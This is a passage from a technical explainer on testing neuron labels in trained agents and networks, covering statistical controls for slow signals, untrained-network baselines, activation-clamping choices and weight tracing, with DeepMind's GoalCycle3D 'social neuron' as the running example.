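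He tried the test on pairs of two-state signals, 300 steps long, with N = 19. An ordinary test usually found a relationship between unrelated signals. The shift test made this error in 10 of 1,000 cases and detected a real relationship in 869 of 1,000.

When the expert leaves once, its presence is not stationary because it is always there at the start, so those recordings need whole-episode swaps. When the expert switches between present and absent at random, its presence becomes nearly stationary after the first few hundred steps, and the shift test would be suitable.

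None of these tests corrects for the number of neurons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/512, or about 0.0001. Harris's test cannot reach this threshold within one episode, because N must stay below 900, which makes the smallest possible p-value about 0.001. A researcher would have to combine episodes, for instance by shifting each one by its own random amount and averaging the correlations.

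Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when neurons duplicate one another. The alternative is to record the largest correlation among all 512 neurons after each of 1,000 swaps. A neuron's actual correlation has to exceed 95 per cent of these maxima to count as significant. *The value of what's to come*, a 2020 brain-imaging study, applied this correction across the whole brain.

The last safeguard is to retest the neurons on a fresh set of episodes. If 26 neurons pass by chance in the first set, only one or two will pass a 5 per cent test in the second, and about half of those will have the opposite sign. Harris gives the general rule that data used to choose a measure of association should not be used to judge its significance. Fresh episodes also give a fairer estimate of a neuron's strength, since chance has usually inflated the strength of a neuron selected as the strongest. The second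 test must still allow for how slowly the signals change, or about 70 per cent of unrelated neurons will pass both times.

### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists learned how much this matters from studying the striatum, a deep brain region that helps control which actions an animal takes. Many studies had reported neurons there that encode action values, the rewards the animal expects from each available action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) argued that none of the evidence was sound.

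They simulated a learner that chose between two actions. The chance of reward stayed fixed within a block of trials and changed between blocks. After each choice, the learner updated the value Q of the chosen action:

Q ← Q + 0.1 × (reward − Q)

Action values change slowly, since a reward raises a value of 0.5 only to 0.55. The standard analysis regressed each neuron's spike count on both action values and labelled the neuron an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two coefficients was significant.

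Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this analysis to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. It labelled 42 per cent of them action-value neurons, the same share it found among simulated neurons that did encode action values. When they paired the simulated action values with real recordings from unrelated experiments, the analysis labelled 36 per cent of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per cent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons. Doubling the number of blocks did not correct the error.

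Their main remedy was the equivalent of an episode swap. A neuron passed only if it was more strongly related to the action values of its own session than to those of other sessions:

| Neurons | Standard analysis | Compared with other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, encode an action value | 42% | 29% |
| Simulated, drift at random | 42% | About 10%, as expected by chance |
| Recorded in the rat basal ganglia during learning | 32% | 3.6% |

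The last row uses a stricter threshold, at which chance alone would give about 2 per cent. The basal ganglia are a group of brain regions that includes the striatum.

Their other objection does not depend on neurons drifting. They simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing each action without computing action values, along with neurons that track this probability. The standard analysis labelled 38 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons. The probability of a choice depends on the difference between the two action values, so it is correlated with both, and in noisy data often only one of the correlations reaches significance. Comparing each neuron with both the sum and the difference of the two reward probabilities better distinguishes action-value neurons from neurons that track choice, because an action-value neuron should be related to both. In simulations where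 the reward probabilities changed at random from trial to trial, 32 per cent of true action-value neurons passed this double test, compared with 5 per cent of neurons that tracked choice.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their earlier recordings from 27 rats. They used four tests that keep signals slow. One was the session swap, and another generated artificial sessions from a model of each animal's learning. The other two broke each neuron's activity into waves and randomised the timing of the waves but kept their strengths, which scrambles the signal but keeps it equally slow. On simulated neurons with no signal, all four tests had false-positive rates of about 5 per cent.

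On the real recordings, three of the tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except one part of the striatum. The session swap found fewer, but still more than chance in several areas. Shin and colleagues think the swap was too strict for their experiment. The better side changed with every new block, and the blocks were similar in length, so action values in different sessions rose and fell together or in opposition. A swap in GoalCycle3D would have the same problem if the expert left at similar times in every episode.

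The reply makes it likely that some of the signals are real. It gives weaker support for calling the cells "action-value neurons", since many of the neurons related to an action value also tracked the sum or the difference of the two values. Shin and colleagues conclude that neurons mix these quantities in varying proportions.

Practice has since changed. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) builds its null distributions to allow for slow drift in the recordings. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025) warns that slow signals can produce false positives even with proper cross-validation, and compares each result with 1,000 artificial sessions. The same test would be easy to run for the social neuron, because the program can draw any number of new expert schedules from the random process that controls dropout. Goal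 entries depend on the agent's own behaviour, so the labels for them have to come from other real episodes.

### Comparing with an untrained network

A neuron that passes all these tests is reliably related to the label, but training may not have caused that relationship. A network with random weights still transforms its inputs, so some of its neurons will respond to prominent features of those inputs.

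To run this control on the DeepMind agent, a researcher would give the same network random weights, feed it the observations that the trained agent received, and repeat the whole search. The recorded observations are needed because a random network acting on its own would seldom enter a sphere. The random network's memory would contain traces of the current LIDAR reading, including the avatar markers, but little about the past. With small random weights and no added bias, the forget gate stays near σ(0) = 0.5, so only about 0.1 per cent of a cell state is left after ten steps. If the best random neuron separated "present" from "absent" as well as the social neuron does, the search would have found a property of the sensors.

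MED, the agent trained without the attention loss, is close to such a control. It had the same sensors and memory, but a probe on its belief state did poorly, so sensors and wiring alone probably do not produce a social neuron. The comparison is imperfect because MED also moved differently and so received different observations. The team describes no such comparison for neuron 123.

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) used untrained networks to challenge the tradition of naming neurons for what makes them fire. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot, head-direction cells when it faces a particular way, and border cells when it is near a wall. Luo and colleagues built a virtual room and took pictures from 289 positions, in 24 directions at each. They fed the pictures to object-recognition networks, some trained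 and some with random weights.

Many neurons in these networks met standard criteria for place, head-direction or border cells. Linear decoders could read the viewer's position, heading and distance to the nearest wall from the activations, even in untrained networks. The team then removed the neurons that best fitted each cell type and refitted the decoders. Accuracy barely changed, and removing the same number of random neurons had a similar effect. Removing the neurons with the largest decoder weights did more damage, but some decoding was still possible.

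The journal eLife published critical reviews with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. One reviewer argued that most of the network's tuned neurons responded to a combination of place and direction, whereas many real place cells respond to place alone. Another pointed out that real spatial cells keep working in the dark, where a network that depends on vision would have no useful input. The reviewers also objected that decoding a position is different from navigating, so the removal experiment does not show that an animal could navigate without these cells. Luo and colleagues answered that they were offering a null model and a warning, not an account of the brain.

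Their warning is right, and so is the reviewers' point that the strength of an effect in a control has to be compared with its strength in the data. For the DeepMind agent, finding a neuron in a random network that responds to the expert would mean little. The useful comparison is between the best AUC in the trained agent and the best AUC in each of many random networks.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning to navigate need the same check. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) trained agents to find a hidden platform and mapped the activations of a layer of 16 neurons. Some neurons resembled place cells or head-direction cells, and agents with more direction-sensitive neurons went straight to the platform more often. This correlation is better evidence than the maps alone, but an agent's route also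 determines which places and directions it samples. Feeding the same set of routes to every network, trained and untrained, would remove this difference in sampling.

In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) studied a model that had no navigation task and learned only to extract slowly changing, sparse features from what a simulated animal saw. The type of cell it developed depended solely on the statistics of its input, and therefore on how the animal moved.

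### Grid cells and the choice of training target

The training target a researcher picks can also build in a pattern. The best-known dispute about this concerns grid cells, which fire at many spots that form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to do path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. Neurons with grid-like patterns appeared in the network. An agent that used the network navigated unfamiliar mazes well and took shortcuts, which the team presented as support for the theory that grid cells help animals navigate.

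In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete accept that grid-like neurons can appear in trained networks but dispute the explanation. They trained many networks on path integration, and almost all learned the task, but almost none developed grid-like neurons. Grids appeared only when the networks were trained to output the activity of simulated place cells that had been carefully tuned in particular ways. In a summary of the work, Schaeffer gives the example that grids appear with place cells 12 cm wide but vanish at 11 or 13 cm. The grid-like neurons also lacked properties of real grid cells, such as forming several groups with distinct spacings in fixed ratios.

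In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete says that the networks usually solve the task without grid cells if any of the special requirements on their output is relaxed. A researcher who had never heard of grid cells would have been very unlikely to discover them this way.

Path integration may still help explain grid cells. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) interprets them as an accurate code for path integration under biological constraints. On that view, a network trained without those constraints would not necessarily form grids, so their absence is evidence against path integration as a complete explanation but not as part of one. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) still cites grid-like patterns in trained networks as support for the link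 between grid cells and path integration. The main question is whether the added constraints are independently justified or were chosen because they produce grids.

The concern about built-in tuning applies less strongly to DeepMind's social neuron, because the attention loss only indirectly encourages the agent to represent whether the expert is present. One could vary the weight of that loss or have the agent predict only the expert's direction. If a social neuron still appeared, it would depend less on the researchers' choices.

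Tuning that exists before training may still matter to the trained agent. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) reports that in rat pups, the collective activity of grid-cell networks already had its characteristic doughnut-shaped structure ten days after birth, before the pups opened their eyes or explored. The control shows only that learning the task is not needed to explain the tuning.

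### Looking only at the strongest activations

Researchers often name a neuron after what the moments of its highest activation have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can go wrong. They ran sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and, for each chosen neuron, listed the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences described dated events, and the top sentences from novels had characters pulling objects out of pockets and bags.

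Members of the team then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

A random direction (a random weighted combination of neurons) thus looked as meaningful as a neuron. Each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for these results. Each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. People also find patterns too readily, and some annotators reported them far more often than others.

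Some neurons did track something general. The team split each neuron's activations into five bands, from lowest to highest, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs in any one collection, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance, and for 1.9 per cent of pairs in all four collections at once.

The same problem arises with agents. Because activations change slowly, the ten highest in an episode may be ten consecutive steps of a single visit to a sphere, so a researcher should take at most one moment from each episode. The top moments can also leave out most of a neuron's activity. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0.6 during the 100 steps an agent spends inside spheres and 0.4 during the 300 steps it spends climbing slopes. The highest 100 activations would all come from spheres,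 although the neuron is active for three times as many steps on slopes. Sampling moments from every range of activation would reveal the activity on slopes.

A language model neuron can be tested on a new text collection. For an agent, the equivalent is a new kind of episode, such as one with steeper ground, more obstacles, or an expert that is noisy or absent. A neuron that appears to encode the goal in all of these episodes has passed a harder test than one that does so in four examples. The researcher who labels the neuron should also judge activation traces from random neurons and random directions without knowing the source of each trace.

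Researchers have since applied the term "interpretability illusion" to experiments that change activations. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing activations along a chosen direction can mislead researchers about what a network uses. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, responded that their definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method.

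## Testing whether the agent uses the neuron

The agent may not use a neuron even if a probe can easily decode information from it. If the weight from the social neuron to the policy head were 0.01, the neuron's change of 0.15 when the expert leaves would change the head's input by only 0.0015, which is probably too small to alter an action.

The DeepMind agent's attention loss trains a prediction head to estimate the co-player's position from the belief state, and that head plays no part in choosing actions. A neuron that encodes the expert's presence might therefore be used only for that estimate. To find out, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation while the agent acts and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

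### What DeepMind changed

Bhoopchand and colleagues' "causal interventions" randomised activations only in the probe's test data, so they needed only the recordings from the 200 episodes, not the agent itself. The results would be the same whether the policy head gives the social neuron a large weight or ignores it. Neither the article nor its supplement reports a run in which the agent acts with an altered neuron.

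Changing what the agent observes, as the team did by reversing the expert's direction, does not show which neurons caused the change in behaviour. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that steers a lander. When the lander was too far to the right, one neuron was active and the agent fired the left engine. When the researchers shifted the lander to the left, the neuron switched off and the agent fired the main engine instead. They take this to confirm that the neuron triggers the correction, but moving the lander also changes the activity of every other neuron that depends on its position, and any of those could have caused the change of engine.

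### What to replace the activation with

A researcher who overrides a neuron has to choose a new value for it, and that choice can determine the result. The table uses the two levels from DeepMind's plot, about 0 with the expert present and 0.15 without, and assumes that the expert is present half the time.

| Intervention | Value the social neuron takes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | Zero is the neuron's "present" level |
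| Replacing with the mean | 0.075 | The neuron seldom takes this value |
| Resampling from other moments | 0 or 0.15 at random | Half the draws change nothing |
| Swapping from a matched episode | The value from an episode that differs only in the expert | Matched episodes are hard to construct |
| Clamping | Any value the researcher chooses, held throughout | Extreme values can break the agent |

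Zeroing is the simplest option, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network. Zero is clearly not neutral for the social neuron. Zeroing that neuron while the expert is in view would change almost nothing, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use it. Zeroing neuron 123, the goal neuron, would hold it at its level between spheres.

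*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a neuron's activation into its mean and its variation around that mean. Zeroing the neuron removes both, while replacing the activation with its mean removes only the variation. If a neuron always stays between 1.9 and 2.1, the layers that read it may depend on the constant 2, and zeroing it could cause damage unrelated to the information in the variation. The mean works less well for a neuron with two levels, because it falls between them. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the neuron's most common value instead. For the social neuron, that would mean clamping it to its "present" or "absent" level, whichever is more common.

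Resampling uses only values that the neuron takes. However, drawing a new value at every step would make the social neuron jump between its levels about 900 times in an 1,800-step episode, whereas the expert in training switched at most about 40 times on average. Copying the neuron's whole trace from another episode avoids this. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that resampling and mean replacement delete only the information that varies across the reference data. Using only reference moments when the expert is present is therefore a useful control, because it preserves the presence signal and changes only the neuron's other signals.

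The most precise replacement value for the neuron's activation comes from a matched episode. In GoalCycle3D, a researcher could copy the simulation partway through an episode, remove the expert from the copy, and make the agent take the same actions in both versions for the next 50 steps. The neuron's activation in the copy is then what it would have been without the expert. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses matched inputs to keep activations within their normal range. Its main result, that removing the neurons tied to one kind of task hurts that kind more than others, also held with zeroing and mean replacement, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on the replacement value.

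Even a matched value can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that repeatedly swapping single activations between natural states must eventually do this, under fairly simple assumptions about the shape those states form. For example, suppose two neurons' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The states (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both inside it, but copying the second neuron's value from the second state into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

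The DeepMind agent has a small group of social neurons, so swapping the activation of only one would make that neuron signal "absent" while the others signal "present". This contradiction might cause any odd behaviour that followed, so it makes sense to clamp the group together as well as one neuron at a time.

### How the memory can undo a change

The DeepMind neurons are outputs of an LSTM, which also has a cell state for each output. Suppose a social neuron's cell state is 0.17 and its output gate is 0.9, so its output is 0.9 × tanh(0.17) = 0.15. A researcher sets the output to 0 for one step. If the forget gate is 0.99 and the input gate is nearly closed, the cell state at the next step is 0.168 and the output returns to 0.15, so the edit lasts for only one step out of 1,800.

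Clamping the output at every step prevents this, because in a standard LSTM the cell state affects the rest of the network only through the output. But the cell state keeps its contents, so the old signal can return as soon as the clamp ends. Other neurons may carry the same information, and the LIDAR readings supply it again whenever the expert is in view.

The researcher could instead edit the cell state, where a change persists without repeated edits. With a forget gate of 0.95, about half of the change remains after 14 steps. But the output gate determines how much of it reaches the output, so the researcher needs to record the change in both the cell state and the output.

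Robot memories can refill in a similar way. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested Mem-0, a robot control model that stores past observations in a memory bank. When they emptied the bank mid-task, the model refilled it with new observations, but it also replaced its "anchor", a separately stored record, with one made from the later observations. The robot then completed 6 of 36 tasks, compared with 26 without the disruption. Restoring the original 4,096-byte anchor raised the number to 20.

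Bush and colleagues dealt with the problem of persistence in their Sokoban agent, which learned by reinforcement learning. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and tried to make the agent take the long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the cell state at squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route until the agent had moved past it. As a control, they added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size:

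| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe | Agent pushes a box the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure averages five probes on 200 levels, most of which are rotated or reflected copies of 25 designs. The success rate with untrained probes had a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points, so some random vectors must have rerouted the agent often and others hardly at all. A single random control could therefore be very misleading.

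The edits changed a combination of 32 numbers at each square, so they show that the agent uses a direction but don't test any single neuron. Neuron-level edits may be possible in such agents, because Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a similar Sokoban network stores its future moves in particular channels of its memory.

### The missing experiment

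The same approach would work on the DeepMind agent. The researcher would freeze its weights and run it on held-out tasks with the social neuron clamped at 0.15, its "absent" level, while leaving the expert's behavior and the agent's sensors unchanged. The researcher would then calculate CT from the agent's scores in episodes with the expert present throughout, present for the first half, and never present.

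The scores below are invented to show how the comparison would work. In every condition, the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 when alone.

| Condition (invented scores) | Expert present throughout | Expert leaves halfway | CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 18 | 16 | 0.85 |
| Social neuron clamped to "absent" | 10 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Random neuron clamped | 17 | 15 | 0.80 |

For the second row, the calculation is:

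CT = ½ × (10 − 0)/20 + ½ × (6 − 0)/20 = 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40

Clamping the social neuron lowers CT by 0.45, and clamping a random neuron lowers it by 0.05. The random neuron is a control, because almost any interference with a network may lower performance. Suppose the researcher runs 100 tasks in each condition, and the difference between altered and unaltered scores on the same task has a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the change in CT is then about 0.018, so even the random neuron's drop of 0.05 would be statistically significant. A significant drop would therefore be weak evidence that the agent uses the social neuron in particular.

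Bush and colleagues' results suggest that one random neuron is too few for a control. A better control would draw 99 neurons whose activations vary about as much as the social neuron's and clamp each one in turn, moving it by a similar number of standard deviations. If clamping the social neuron caused the largest drop of all 100, an ordinary neuron would have had a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first.

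The formula can also miss damage that an edit does to the agent's movement. Such damage should lower the solo score, but a score that is already 0 can't fall much further. The researcher should therefore measure walking speed and collisions as well.

A drop in CT does not show *why* the agent does worse. It could have stopped paying attention to the expert, or it could be running in circles. On the other hand, an agent that stops following because the neuron signals "absent" might lose no points at all, if it already remembers the route. The interpretation of the neuron needs to predict particular behaviour:

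| Clamp | Situation | Prediction if the neuron switches the agent between following and remembering |
|---|---|---|
| "Absent" from the first step | Expert in view | Behaves as it does alone |
| "Absent" after two laps | Expert reverses direction | Keeps running the old way |
| "Present" after the expert has left | Agent knows the route | Stops running the route and looks for an expert |
| "Absent" | Agent already alone | No change |

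In the second test, both directions earn the same reward, so clamping should hardly change the agent's score. The agent's direction would show whether it had stopped following the expert. The researcher first has to confirm that the unaltered agent reverses when the expert does. In the last row, which checks the method itself, the clamp removes only small fluctuations, so if it harms the agent, the agent depends on them.

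Zhang and colleagues show why a change in action is not enough to establish that an agent uses its memory to choose correctly. They built pairs of histories that ended in the same scene but required different choices, such as which of two empty trays to return a block to. They then compared Mem-0's actions when given the memory from each history. In a block-swapping task, changing the memory altered the action in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray the robot headed for. In the block-returning task, the action also changed in all 64 pairs. The robot's choice was right 73 per cent of the time, but it chose correctly with both memories on every repeat in only 20 pairs.

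In a much stronger result from the same work, the researchers replaced a robot's stored history partway through the block-returning task with one from an episode with the opposite target. With each of the two models tested, all 48 continuations then went to the target in the replacement history. When the researchers replaced a history with a copy of itself, the robot succeeded in 48 of 48 continuations with one model and 47 with the other. Replacing a whole history is a much larger intervention than clamping one neuron, but the clamping experiment should aim for a prediction this specific.

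*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) tests what a set of activations encodes by swapping in the activations from another run and checking where the robot's arm reaches. If they encode which object the robot was asked for, the arm should reach for the object requested in the other run, wherever it is in the current scene. If they encode a location, the arm should go to that location, whatever is there.

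The equivalent test for neuron 123 is to clamp it at its "inside" level while the agent is halfway between two spheres. If the agent uses the neuron to register that it has arrived, it should turn early towards the sphere after next. If it keeps heading for the next sphere, it may be relying on other neurons or on its sensors.

Caution is also needed if clamping the social neuron has no effect, because the agent may not use the neuron or another neuron may be doing the same job. Clamping the whole social group would help distinguish these possibilities, though neurons outside the group could also carry the information.

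### A maze network that researchers could redirect

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind on another reinforcement learning agent, which was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. It reached the cheese in 71 per cent of the roughly 5,200 mazes where it had to choose between the two.

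The network computes each move from an image of the whole maze, so it has no memory that could undo an edit. The team examined a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the maze, so the layer has 32,768 neurons. The team inspected the activations and found 11 channels that were active near the cheese, wherever it was.

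They first replaced these channels' activations with values from other mazes. If the channels represent the position of the cheese, this should redirect the agent only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. The team looked at the agent's most likely move where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, that move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese positions differed and 11 per cent when they matched.

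A random control makes the result look weaker. Averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes, resampling changed the agent's action probabilities by these amounts:

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As Mini and colleagues predicted, the cheese's position matters for the cheese channels and not for the random ones. But the cheese channels change the agent's behaviour more than random channels do even when the cheese has not moved, so they probably carry other information too. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suggest that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects on the agent's actions.

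They then edited a single neuron, setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the grid position for a target location in the maze. The agent often went to the target and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, calculated the probability that the agent would take each step of the direct path to the target, and took the geometric mean. For a four-step path with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the result is the fourth root of 0.324, or about 0.75.

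The average score over all target squares in 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when the team set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. These scores are averages per step, not success rates. An agent that took each correct step with a probability of 0.647 would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1.3 per cent of the time, although it could still reach the target after a wrong turn.

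The edits raised the chance of reaching targets at every distance from the agent's usual route to the corner, but targets far from that route remained harder to reach. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the team did not find. The team chose the value of +5.5 by hand on one maze.

Another experiment changed the activations of the whole layer. The team subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this difference from the layer's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. An intervention may work in only one direction, so there is good reason to clamp the social neuron to "present" as well as "absent".

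### Steering neurons in robot models

Recent work on clamping neurons in robots mostly concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers build these models by training an existing language and image model to imitate recorded robot movements, so the neurons in the two studies below did not come from reinforcement learning.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, labelled neurons without recording any behaviour. Each neuron they studied adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running state, and they labelled the neuron by the words in the model's vocabulary that this vector makes more likely. They grouped neurons whose words related to "fast", "slow", "up" and so on, then clamped each group while the model ran. The DeepMind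 agent has no vocabulary, so its neurons can be labelled only from recordings.

In simulation, clamping groups of 10 or 20 "fast" neurons in the OpenVLA model made the robot's hand move 28 per cent further on average than clamping "slow" ones. Researchers also tested a second model, π0-FAST, on a real robot arm, with ten runs per condition. Clamping "low" neurons produced the lowest movements and clamping "slow" neurons the slowest, while clamping "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Clamping random neurons had little effect, which supports the labels.

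The speed test on the real arm was less direct than the height test. To compare the conditions fairly, the team computed every version's next movement at each step but carried out only the unaltered version's. The result shows that the clamp changes the movement the model proposes in a given situation, but not how the arm would behave if it acted on those proposals for a whole task.

In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Babu, Kotevska and colleagues clamped ten movement-related neurons in OpenVLA at a value of 20 while the robot carried out simulated tasks. Average success on four sets of tasks fell from 71 per cent to 27 per cent when the clamp was meant to raise the arm, and to 1.8 per cent when it was meant to speed the arm up. The clamp also often failed to produce the intended movement. Averaged over the four sets, the hand was about 4 cm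 lower than without the clamp in the arm-raising test, and in the speed test it moved at 12.3 cm per second instead of 14.2.

Babu and colleagues prefer measures that count only the height or speed above a threshold, and the clamp had the intended effect on these measures on average. But the height measure adds up over the whole run, so a robot that fails and keeps moving until time runs out may score higher for that reason alone.

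Their solution is to adjust the clamp at every step. One controller strengthens or weakens it according to how far the arm is from the target height or speed. Another is trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to apply it, and is rewarded for both steering and finishing the task. With the second controller, the success rate was 74 per cent for height and 76 per cent for speed, slightly above the unaltered model's. But the arm's average height and speed, and the threshold measures, were almost the same as without steering. On these tasks, the controller may have preserved success mainly by steering very little.

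It did better on a second set of tasks, raising the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm per second while success rose from 40 to 49 per cent. A clamping experiment on the social neuron should likewise report both the behaviour it was meant to change and how well the agent still performs. It should start at 0.15, a value the neuron reaches without clamping, before trying stronger values.

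## Tracing what drives a neuron and what reads it

Clamping can show that an agent's behaviour depends on a neuron, but not where the neuron's signal comes from or how it reaches the actions. The weights can show both. A neuron's incoming weights determine what raises or lowers its activation, and its outgoing weights determine what that activation affects. A label such as "expert present" implies that signals about the expert drive the neuron through its incoming weights. If the agent's own speed drives it instead, the label is wrong, even if it fitted the recordings well.

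### A neuron's activation as a sum

In a simple recurrent network without gates, a neuron's next activation is

h(t) = tanh( w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + u₁h₁(t−1) + u₂h₂(t−1) + … + b )

The x's are the current inputs, the h's inside the brackets are the activations from the previous step, w and u are weights, and b is a constant. Each product of a weight and an activation is one contribution to the sum.

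Take an imaginary neuron with three inputs and no constant. Recordings show that its activation drops when the expert leaves, so a researcher has labelled it a social neuron. The table compares the last step with the expert and the first step without it:

| Input | Weight | Value with expert | Contribution | Value without expert | Contribution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar in view | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
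| Agent's own speed | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.3 | 0.24 | −0.48 |
| Neuron's previous activation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | 1.22 | | 0.54 | −0.68 |

The activation falls from tanh(1.22) = 0.84 to tanh(0.54) = 0.49, and speed accounts for 71 per cent of the change in the sum inside the tanh. The trace predicts that in new episodes, the activation will fall only to 0.77 if the expert leaves and the agent keeps running, and to 0.63 if the agent slows down while the expert stays.

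The next step is to follow the outgoing weights. Suppose the neuron has a weight of 2.0 to the value output and 0.05 to the policy output that controls forward movement. The drop of 0.35 then lowers the value estimate by 0.7 and the movement output by less than 0.02. Value estimates guide training but are not used to choose actions afterwards, so this neuron's direct effect on behaviour would be tiny. It could still affect behaviour indirectly through its weights to other neurons in the memory at the next time step.

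Looking only at the largest weights, without the activations, can be misleading. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) found that the size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its importance in a small network with just enough neurons for its task, about 50, and no penalty on large weights. The correlation rose as the network grew, and was high under an L1 penalty.

Tracing a neuron's inputs back only one layer can also mislead. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares weights with measured activity in a language model. The words with the strongest direct weights to one of the model's internal features were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to what the feature responds to. Another feature a few layers earlier drove it through an extremely strong connection.

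### What the gates do to the sum

In an LSTM, the input gate scales each addition to the cell state, and the forget gate shrinks what is already there. Suppose the additions at three successive steps are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, and the forget gate is 0.9 at the second step and 0.5 at the third. If the cell state starts at zero, it ends as:

c = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.71

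This split by timestep is exact. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (2017) uses it to score how much each word in a text contributes to the network's answer. Later forget gates shrink the contributions of earlier words.

The split by input is harder, because the gates depend on the same inputs as the candidate. Imagine that input A drives the candidate, which equals tanh(2A), and input B opens the input gate, which equals σ(6B − 3):

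| Inputs | Input gate | Candidate | Added to the cell state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| B only | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Nearly all of the 0.92 requires both inputs, so no division of it between A and B is the correct one.

Curved functions make it hard to divide credit between inputs, even when two inputs feed the same gate. If each adds 2 to the sum inside σ, the first raises the gate from 0.50 to 0.88 and the second raises it from 0.88 to 0.98. Whichever input is added first is credited with 0.38 and the other with 0.10. Averaging over the two orders gives each 0.24, but averaging is a convention.

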